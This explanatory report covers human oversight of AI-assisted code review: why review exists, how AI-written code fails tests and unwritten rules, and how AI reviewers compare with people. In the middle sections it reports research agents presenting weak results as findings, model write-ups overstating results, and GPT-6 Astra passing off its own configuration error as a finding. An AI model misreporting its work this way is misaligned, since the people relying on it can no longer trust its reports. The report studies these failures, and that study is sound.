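# Human oversight of AI-assisted software development: knowledge gaps and accountability in code review

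## What is code review, and where does AI enter it?

In code review, someone other than the person who submitted a proposed change to a program examines the change before it is added. Software teams keep their source code in a shared store, the codebase. To change it, a developer opens a pull request, a page where colleagues can read, discuss and approve the proposed change. Once it is approved, someone merges the change, which means accepting it into the codebase. The developer who submits the pull request is called its author and is accountable for the change, whether or not they wrote the code. Until a few years ago this distinction hardly mattered, because authors wrote their own code.

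### One change, from complaint to merge

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains about being charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. A developer finds the line that checks whether the order total is "more than" 50. It should check for "at least" 50, and the fix takes one or two characters.

The developer makes the fix in a separate working copy, adds an automated test for an order of exactly 50 euros, and opens a pull request with a short description of what changed and why. Software then builds the program and runs its tests, so that a broken change shows up before a colleague reviews it. The developer picks one or more reviewers, or a tool suggests them. The reviewer opens the diff, a view that marks the removed and added lines. She can read this one in seconds, but judging it takes longer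 because she has to know what else in the program depends on the delivery rule. Suppose she remembers that the part of the program that prints invoices calculates delivery separately. She attaches a comment to the changed line and asks whether invoices need the same fix. The developer finds that they do, corrects a second file and replies. She reads the new version and approves it, and the developer merges it.

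She could also have rejected the change or asked for another round. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle of comment, reply and revision, which continues until someone merges or closes the pull request. During this cycle, the author explains and revises the change, while the reviewer has to understand it and decide whether to accept it.

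Reviewers often need more than a review tool to understand a code change. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), watched developers at Microsoft use CodeFlow, an internal review tool that more than 40,000 people there had used. CodeFlow had inline comments, a marked-up diff and something close to live chat, but reviewers still ran the changed code themselves, sent emails, and in 20% to 40% of cases talked to the code's author in person.

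Today's code review is a lighter version of the code inspection, which Michael Fagan of IBM set out in 1976. An inspection had fixed roles (moderator, designer, coder, tester) and five steps: overview, preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up. The group went through the code line by line in long meetings, and Fagan reported that inspections could catch most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%. The meeting turned out to be the weak part. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites Lawrence Votta's finding that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, and a later comparison by Johnson and Tjahjono that found no significant difference in detection with and without a meeting. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache lived too far apart to meet, so they reviewed one another's changes by email. Web tools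 followed, including Google's Mondrian in 2006 and, in 2008, GitHub, the hosting site that made the pull request popular.

### What review is for

Catching errors was the point of Fagan's inspections. Bacchelli and Bird wanted to know whether it was still the point of the lighter kind. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers in 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by content, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The programmers ranked their three main reasons for reviewing code:

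| Purpose | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 44% | 23% | 11% |
| Improving code (readability, consistency, unused code) | 39% | 24% | 15% |
| Finding alternative solutions | 17% | 23% | 17% |
| Spreading knowledge | 8% | 14% | 16% |
| Team awareness | 9% | 12% | 17% |
| Shared ownership of the code | 6% | 11% | 10% |

The first-place shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have put more than one purpose first. The order is therefore more reliable than the exact figures. Managers agreed about defects, which 44% of them gave as the top reason, but only four mentioned alternative solutions.

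The comments that reviewers actually wrote had a different balance, with 29% about improvements and 14% about defects. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 concerned logic and five concerned security. The logic errors were mostly simple mistakes like the delivery bug, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case. Counting comments is a crude measure, because it misses what programmers fixed beforehand knowing a colleague would look, and because one comment on a bad design can matter more than many on variable names. But the interviews gave a similar picture, as some developers complained that their colleagues focused on formatting because it was easy to criticize.

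Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough to find anything deeper. One senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the purpose that demands the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers who know the files give different feedback, according to 82%, who mostly described it as deeper, addressing subtle defects and better approaches instead of naming and style. The study covers a single company in 2012, but Newman and colleagues, including Bird, define code review in 2026 by nearly the same list of purposes.

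Finding defects and tidying passages improve the code, while spreading knowledge changes what people know. Once the invoices are right, customers have no reason to care who noticed the error. But through the delivery fix, the author also learned that two parts of the program calculate delivery, and the reviewer learned that somebody had just changed both. An AI reviewer could have told the author about the invoices, so the author might have learned the same thing without her. With only an AI reviewer, though, no colleague would have read the change and learned about it.

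Awareness also depends on people reading the notices they receive. One developer whom Bacchelli and Bird observed added his whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would hear of his change before it went in. Managers valued awareness as a safeguard too, because it kept anyone from changing the code in secret.

Shared ownership means that several people know a part of the program and feel responsible for it, which takes more than having heard of a change. One manager wrote of grooming "backup developers" for areas where one or two experts held most of the knowledge. Even if a model served as the backup and could explain any file on request, somebody would still have to know enough to judge the explanation and feel responsible for the file.

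### Where AI comes in

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text and code, that can write, explain and criticise code. A coding agent is an AI system, usually built on an LLM, that plans and carries out programming tasks over many steps. In the shop's case, a developer could give an agent the customer's complaint, and the agent would find the line, correct it, add the test and open the pull request. The developer who submits the result is still its author.

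AI can also review code by reading the diff and posting comments or an approval. This output is called AI review, whether or not a person checks it. Using AI to review is independent of using it to write, so a person may review what an agent wrote, an AI reviewer may comment on what a person wrote, or AI may do both jobs. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) shows the possibilities as a square, with one axis for writing and one for reviewing. Each axis runs from human to LLM, and a team can sit anywhere in the square. The diagram came out of a survey of 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, about the next five years of code review. The survey did not focus on AI, but many respondents brought it up. One of them distrusted having AI do both jobs because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it."

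A person may have to review and approve each change before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. Newman and colleagues report that the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, and OWASP, a software security foundation, both require human review of every pull request. Reviewers can judge every change without giving every line the same care. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

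People may instead supervise a process. They decide what the agents check and when a case needs a person, and they monitor how well the process works overall. Kamalı and colleagues propose a design along these lines, in which agents work from the drafting of the pull request through to a retrospective after the merge, and reviewers operate the agents. The design is a hybrid because people still make the decisions at certain gates.

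Code review may also involve no people. StrongDM, a software company that has built what Newman and colleagues call an agent-driven factory, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The argument for such rules is that human deliberation now holds software development back.

A team's actual arrangement can differ from the one in its rules. Someone who approves pull requests without opening them is not reviewing the changes, even if the rules count each approval as a review.

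### How much code AI writes

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the LLM Claude, had to describe its business to investors in a prospectus. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the updated version of 2 November states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the average for 2024. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the 90% figure in October, after the first version of the prospectus came out.

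Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase rose quickly. It was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, as The Decoder reported. By mid-2026 it was above 80%. The leadership's estimate was above 90%, but that also counts scripts and experimental code, so the percentage depends a good deal on what is included. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported.

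Anthropic is not a typical software company, because it sells the tool and its engineers know that tool better than anyone. But people outside the company use coding agents too. One Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The 90% and the factor of 45 should be read with caution for two reasons. The volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, since a good change sometimes makes a program shorter. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much of it a person has read. In a passage of its prospectus quoted by Europa Press, Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

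### Attention, knowledge and accountability

Attention is one limit on human oversight, and forty-nine pull requests in two days make that obvious. Developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues spent a median of about three hours a week on code review, and the number of pull requests competing for reviewers' time is growing. A hurried reviewer of the delivery fix sees a tiny change that looks right and approves it.

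More time would not necessarily help her, because she may lack the knowledge. If she has never worked on that part of the program, she can spend a whole afternoon on the fix and still miss the invoices. The reviewers at Microsoft handled this by walking over and asking the author. That works less well when an agent wrote the change and the author has only skimmed it.

A team with enough time and knowledge can still let the mistake through if it lacks accountability, which means that people expect to have to explain and justify their work to others who can reward or sanction them for it. The author assumes that the AI reviewer looked for other places where the delivery rule applies, and the human reviewer assumes that the author did. Either of them would have found the invoices by looking for ten minutes. Dorner and colleagues observe that developers in such an arrangement stay formally accountable,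 while tools that "cannot themselves bear responsibility" do part of the judging. If the shop keeps billing customers for delivery it promised them free, someone who works there will have to explain why.

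## Does code written by AI still need checking by a person?

Whether code written by AI needs checking by a person depends on how the code fails. It may crash or give a wrong result. It may work but break a convention or requirement that nobody wrote down. Or it may do exactly what the developer asked for while the real problem lies elsewhere. Automatic tests are good at catching the first kind of failure because they run the code and compare the result with what someone expected, but they don't check for anything that nobody thought to expect.

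### One change, three ways to fail

Suppose the online shop lets customers keep a list of saved addresses, and a developer asks a coding agent for a way to delete one. The agent writes a function and a test for it:

```python
def delete_address(address_id):
    db.delete("addresses", address_id)

def test_delete_address():
    address_id = add_address("12 Mill Lane")
    delete_address(address_id)
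    assert address_id not in list_addresses()
```

The function removes the address from the database. The test saves an address, deletes it and checks that it no longer appears in the customer's list. That test and all the shop's older tests pass.

But invoices in this shop do not hold their own copy of the address. The program looks the address up in the database each time someone prints an invoice, so the team never deletes addresses. It marks them as archived:

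```python
def delete_address(address_id):
    db.update("addresses", address_id, archived=True)
```

The customer's list already leaves out archived addresses, so this version also passes the same test. The difference shows up months later, when the accountant reprints an old invoice and the address is blank. A reviewer who knows how invoices work would have caught this in seconds, but nothing in the agent's version looks wrong to anyone else.

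If the function had crashed or deleted another customer's address, the change would not have worked, and a decent test would have caught it. A change can also work as intended but solve the wrong problem. Suppose the team requested it because customers complained about parcels arriving at old addresses, and the cause is that the checkout page preselects the oldest address on the list. Most customers will never tidy their list, so the complaints will continue even with the version that archives addresses. Only someone who knows why the team wanted the change could notice this.

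A failure can move from one of these categories to another. If a developer adds a test that deletes an address and then reprints an old invoice, the test records the unwritten rule, and the agent's version then counts as code that doesn't work.

### Code that does not work

AI has improved fastest at writing code that works, partly because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when software can check each attempt automatically.

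METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person. By that measure, the length of tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every four months in recent years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements for METR in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities kept growing exponentially.

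Models can now also recreate whole programs without seeing the original source code, according to *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. This is about the most favourable case for automatic checking, since the original program shows what the new one should do. Most teams have no original program to compare against, only whatever tests somebody wrote, and a change can pass those tests and still be wrong.

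### Code that breaks unwritten rules

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) measured how far passing automated tests falls short of what a project would accept. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that grade each fix automatically. METR paid four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-generated pull requests for three of these projects. Of those pull requests, 265 had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years ago, and METR did not tell them which fixes were AI-generated.

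The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their own projects had merged all of them. Because human review is noisy, METR treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. METR concludes that projects would not merge roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

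Some rejections concerned code quality, such as wordy code or departures from a project's standards. In others, the change broke code elsewhere or did not properly fix the problem, which fits reviewers' reports of subtly incorrect AI changes. So the gap comes partly from unwritten rules and partly from tests that were not thorough enough to reveal bugs.

METR tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The newest came out in September 2025, so the figure of one half is probably out of date. Even within the study, Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the automatic grader than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more whose only fault was code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved on quality. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than the test scores, but this largely disappeared when it looked only at the models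 that were the best of their time.

The set-up was also hard on the models because they had a single attempt and never saw a reviewer's comment, though it was lenient in that METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. Agents do better when a developer works with them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests generated with Claude Code. The developers had presumably thrown out or corrected the worst attempts before submitting their work, so that figure already includes some checking by a person.

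A project can accept many changes that each look fine and still end up in worse shape. Hao He and colleagues therefore studied whole projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Projects using Cursor often keep a settings file for it in their codebase, so the researchers used the date that file first appeared as the adoption date for 806 projects on GitHub. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor and compared how the two groups changed. The comparison isolates the effect of Cursor only if the adopters would otherwise have developed much like the others.

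In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but that gain was gone after two months. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely faults without running it, and 41% in code complexity. The increase in complexity remained when the researchers controlled for the pace of development, so it wasn't just a result of writing more code. Projects with more warnings and complexity later slowed down, which may explain why the initial gain did not last.

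Complex code can work correctly, and customers never see it, but it is harder for the next person to change. A colleague might therefore object to a change that passes every test. But these results describe early tools. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent only became the default mode in February 2025. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many of them can't have had much review. Today's agents write better code but also a larger share of it, and these two changes have opposite effects on complexity.

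Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) provides more recent evidence on unwritten rules. It describes a benchmark from September that uses private codebases licensed from companies. One task is to fix invoices that are going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate based on the buyer's location, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless of how the business handles tax. The instructions describe the change, but the agent has to use the code and the company's tools to work out how to make it. This resembles the case of the archived addresses, except that here a diligent agent can find the rule.

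Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. With only ten tasks and eight attempts at each, the exact figures don't mean much. An attempt can also fail because of an ordinary bug, not only an overlooked rule. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since replaced the top two models and may well score higher. Still, models that can rebuild entire programs failed most of the time at changes that a company's own engineers make as part of their job.

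Specific Labs was able to score the attempts automatically because someone had first worked out the companies' rules and written checks for them. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, did something similar for open-source projects with its benchmark FrontierCode. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each constructing its tasks, including a list of what they would look for before merging each change. A team can therefore turn a good part of its unwritten rules into automated checks, but this can take many hours of work, and the maintainers could only write down the rules that occurred to them.

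### Solving the wrong problem

It's hard to benchmark whether an agent solves the right problem, because a benchmark normally specifies the problem. The best evidence comes from research and office work, where the agent has to make more decisions itself.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers clearly rejected both agent-written papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

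The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas close to those of the original authors. They then tested them on small handpicked or artificial datasets and presented the resulting weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours, both gave up their most ambitious aims. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though they still judged the work not good enough in their own reviews.

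Those reviews came from other AI systems, which the agents consulted as instructed. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A human researcher who got the same comments might have dropped the approach and started again. Better criticism alone would not have fixed these papers, because no one reading it had the judgment to change the approach.

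Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models from a different test. In this Epoch AI experiment, models had to develop a training method as good as a recent human invention they had not been exposed to. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two later models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed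 to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's daily work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without help. Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

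The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The code had run as written, and no ordinary test would have flagged the report. To catch the mistake, someone had to notice that it was odd for so many capable models to return no answer.

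In November, Epoch AI ran the tests with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The recurring weaknesses were much like those of the research agents. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if they are supposed to check their own work.

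METR's November update also included tasks of this sort. In one, models designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's second-hand account.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary software work. A research question leaves far more for the agent to decide than a request to delete an address, and agents have fewer chances to go wrong on small, clearly described changes. But a person can describe a change clearly and still ask for the wrong thing. The developer in the shop example did this, and an agent that followed the request perfectly would have put the mistake into the product.

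### How fast the evidence is ageing

These failure rates are not necessarily permanent. Hong and colleagues left a basic chart-making task out of their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The tests' average also understates what models can do, because tasks drop out once models master them.

AI has also improved at work that software cannot grade. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects such as web apps, data analysis and architecture. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and in November 2026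 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This sixteenfold rise in about a year suggests that judgment is not beyond these models in principle. Still, a client who used the best of them would get worse work than a professional's more than half the time.

Evidence from working developers has also shifted. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) says that newer models speed developers up, but that its method for measuring this has become unreliable. Speed is a poor measure of quality, but firm-level data in a Harvard study show no clear fall in quality.

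That doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in complexity after projects adopted Cursor. Companies tend to have more tests and reviewers than an open-source project with three contributors, and these may catch problems that the small projects miss. If so, the company data reflect both the AI-written code and the checks on it, and can't show what would happen without those checks. Another possibility is that newer models write cleaner code. Testing these explanations would require comparing similar teams that use the same current models, some with human review and some without.

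### What is left for a person

Developers increasingly rely on automatic tests to check whether code works. An agent can run thousands of them before anyone looks at the change, and they are better suited to catching a wrong condition than a person reading a diff. But people still need to check the tests, especially when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. The test for deleting an address, for example, covered only cases the agent had already considered. A reviewer with ten minutes would probably do more good by looking for cases missing from the tests than by rereading the function.

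The more of its unwritten rules a team writes down, the less it needs a person to check code against them. Some are easy to turn into tests, like the one about old invoices. An agent can find others by searching the codebase, and the results from Specific Labs suggest that agents are getting better at this but still miss a lot. The rest exist only in somebody's memory, often because the situation came up just once, years ago. Only a colleague who remembers such a rule can apply it, and she has to see the change to do so.

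The case for involving a person is strongest in judging whether a change solves the right problem, but reading the code helps least with that judgment. It usually depends on facts outside the codebase, such as a customer's complaint or what the company has decided to sell next year. An agent with access to the complaints might well find that deleting addresses won't stop parcels from going astray. Somebody would still have to decide, preferably before the agent writes any code, whether the shop should change its checkout page instead.

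## Can AI reviewers do the checking?

AI reviewers can do some of the checking that tests leave undone. The systems researchers have studied find some defects that people overlooked. But they miss most of the points that human reviewers raise, and developers on open-source projects reject most of the systems' suggestions. An AI reviewer also adds less if it overlooks the same things as the model that wrote the code.

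### From diff to comment

When the author opens the pull request that deletes a customer's address, the hosting site starts the review tool, which fetches the diff and any other information it uses to judge the change. Simple tools fetch very little besides the diff. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang et al., 2025) studied 16 tools, the most popular of which sends the diff to an LLM one file at a time and posts the answer below each file's changes. From the diff alone, the model can't tell that the invoicing code looks up addresses in the database.

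Newer tools gather more context. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. CodeRabbit first maps which parts of a program depend on which, then adds old bug reports, notes from developers' earlier replies and the output of more than 25 conventional code checkers. With the dependency map, a model might find that the invoice code still needs the deleted address.

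The model then drafts comments, and some tools filter them before anyone sees them. Atlassian, which sells project management software, describes two filters in its Rovo Dev reviewer. A cheap LLM compares each draft with the code and throws out any that are factually wrong. Another model, which Atlassian trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, throws out drafts that are unlikely to lead to a change, such as "This needs improvement". The tool posts the rest on the pull request, and developers can accept a suggested replacement with one click.

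Without filters, AI reviewers would raise many false alarms, because an LLM told to look for faults tends to report some. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models reporting errors in correct code and warns that prompts that also ask for explanations and fixes can make this worse.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that point to a real defect. Recall is the share of the real defects that the comments point to.

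Suppose the shop's pull requests in one week contain ten defects. An AI reviewer posts 20 comments, and six of them each identify a different defect. Its precision is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The team finds this too noisy and sets the filter to post only the five comments the tool rates highest. Four of these identify defects, so precision rises to 80%, but recall falls to 40%. The developers will probably like the tool better, although it now misses two more defects.

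A comment can also be useful without identifying a defect. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, therefore adds a usefulness rate, the share of comments that either identify a defect or make a valid suggestion. If eight of the other 14 comments in the first example suggested sensible improvements, the usefulness rate would be 14 out of 20, or 70%, and recall would still be 60%.

A team can estimate precision by checking the comments it receives. To calculate recall, it would need a complete list of the defects in its code, which no team has. Studies of real projects therefore mostly look at what developers do with the comments, which provides no information about defects that nobody commented on.

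### What developers do with the comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviewers using 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025 from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation concerned one block of changed code, and many included a suggested replacement for it. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if the next edits by the code's author moved the code closer to it and the project merged the result. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones.

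To find out why, the researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions from conversations in which somebody had replied. Of these, 28.7% were wrong. One AI reviewer warned that a program would fail to build because a name lacked its prefix, and the developer answered, "No, there is no problem in the build." In another 24.0%, the AI reviewer had found a real problem but the developer fixed it differently. These cases count as failures in the adoption rate even though the comment was useful. Most of the remaining suggestions were unnecessary, matters of taste, or changes the developer put off.

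People and AI reviewers also gave different kinds of feedback. More than 95% of the AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects. Human reviewers did this too, but in this sample only they asked questions to understand the change or passed on knowledge, for example that the project had renamed something. Such questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code, and a further 4% to 6% of their comments passed on knowledge. Developers adopted 75.8% of the suggestions that came with such knowledge, the highest rate for any kind of feedback.

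The questions may matter more than their adoption rate suggests. A colleague who asks why the shop suddenly deletes addresses could uncover the mistake without knowing anything about invoices. Toolmakers could get an LLM to ask such questions too, so AI reviewers may leave them out partly because of how companies designed the tools.

Sun and colleagues found an even wider gap with older tools, many of which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They collected 22,326 AI comments from 178 projects and could trace what happened after 4,486 of them. Developers acted on 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human comments in the same projects. Tools that commented on a particular block of code did better than those that commented on a whole file. Short comments and comments that included code also led to more changes.

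At Atlassian the gap was much smaller. Over a year and across more than 1,900 of the company's codebases, 38.70% of Rovo Dev's comments led to a change in the code, compared with 44.45% of human comments. Atlassian has an interest in the result because it sells Rovo Dev, and it tested the tool on its own engineers, but a leading software engineering conference accepted the study. One plausible reason for the smaller gap is that Atlassian trained Rovo Dev's filter to let through the kind of comment that leads to changes.

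| Study | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Developer acted on the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Developer adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Atlassian | Comment led to a code change | 38.7% | 44.5% |

The criteria differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, though, human comments did better.

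Atlassian also reports that the median time from opening to completing a pull request fell by 30.8%, and that engineers wrote 35.6% fewer comments. It presents the second figure as a saving, but the figure doesn't show which kinds of comments were lost. Some may have been about formatting, and losing those does no harm, but others may have been the questions and explanations that AI reviewers rarely supply.

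A later study of 1.02 million pull requests, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), found that reviews involving AI agents were associated with faster decisions in some groups of projects, but not with better review quality. The researchers measured quality through warning signs in the process, such as very large changes or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that a team switches on for every change automatically triggers the second warning sign, so this is weak evidence that reviews got worse.

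### Usefulness or trust?

Developers may reject AI suggestions because the suggestions are bad, or because they don't trust the tool enough to consider them. Their replies give some idea of the reason. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had answered, and sorted the answers with an LLM that they had first checked against their own judgments. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

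According to developers' replies, 58% of the rejected comments were invalid, mostly because the problem did not exist. The other 42% were valid, but the developer had chosen the criticised solution on purpose or preferred their own style. One comment, for example, asked for error handling in prototype code. When developers reply, they usually give a specific reason, which suggests that many rejections aren't simply due to distrust. The share of comments developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years, as the tool improved.

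But more than 90% of the 332,693 CodeRabbit comments on the same projects got no reply. Some developers will have fixed the problem without replying, and others will never have read the comment.

Outside judges rate AI reviewers more favorably. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), two people with access to the whole codebase examined 92 comments by four AI reviewers and judged 84% useful. A comment counted as useful if it pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement, which is a lower standard than being worth a busy developer's time. Two of the four tools averaged more than seven comments per pull request, and a developer might agree with all of them but act on only one.

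Trust in a tool also depends on how accurate its earlier comments were. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One said that when checks produce too many false positives, "you stop reading them". Low precision then reduces recall in practice, because the developer also skips the correct comments.

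The researchers then built two versions of an AI assistant and had ten developers try both on real pull requests. The first began with a summary and a list of possible problems, while the second only answered questions. Most participants preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Some preferred to review code they knew well themselves, asking questions when necessary. One worried that concentrating on the assistant's list would make them miss other problems. The researchers recorded preferences but not how many defects the developers found.

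Noise might even affect which changes go into a project. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged a smaller share of the pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed. In 60.2% of 98 such pull requests that were closed, no more than 30% of the comments were worth attention. The paper attributes the lower merge rate to noise, but people on the projects may have left changes unreviewed because they didn't want them, and those changes would have failed whatever the AI comments were like.

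An adoption rate therefore depends on whether a comment is correct, whether it is worth acting on and whether the developer read it fairly. Researchers could isolate the effect of trust by showing developers the same comments without revealing whether a person or a model wrote them, as METR did with the fixes it showed to maintainers, but none of these adoption studies hid the authorship.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

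Benchmarks can measure recall because their makers know in advance what there is to find. Zhang and colleagues built one, c-CRAB, from 234 human comments on 184 pull requests. They used an LLM to turn each comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the code addresses the comment. An AI reviewer reviews the original change, and a coding agent revises the code based on that review. If the test passes, the AI reviewer has in effect raised the same point as the person.

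Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. All four together passed 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100%, but only because the tests come from their comments.

The tests are also strict about how the author should fix a problem. In one case, a human reviewer objected that a text field could run out of space and asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit but suggested raising or documenting it, and the test failed. Most of the tests (82%) inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so a correct finding with a different remedy may often fail.

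The AI reviewers commented more often than human reviewers on unusual inputs and testing, and less often on design, documentation and ease of maintenance. They passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests about maintenance. One human reviewer had asked the author to read a setting the same way the rest of the project did. Coding agents also break unwritten rules like this one, and a model that lacks this information when writing code is unlikely to have it when reviewing.

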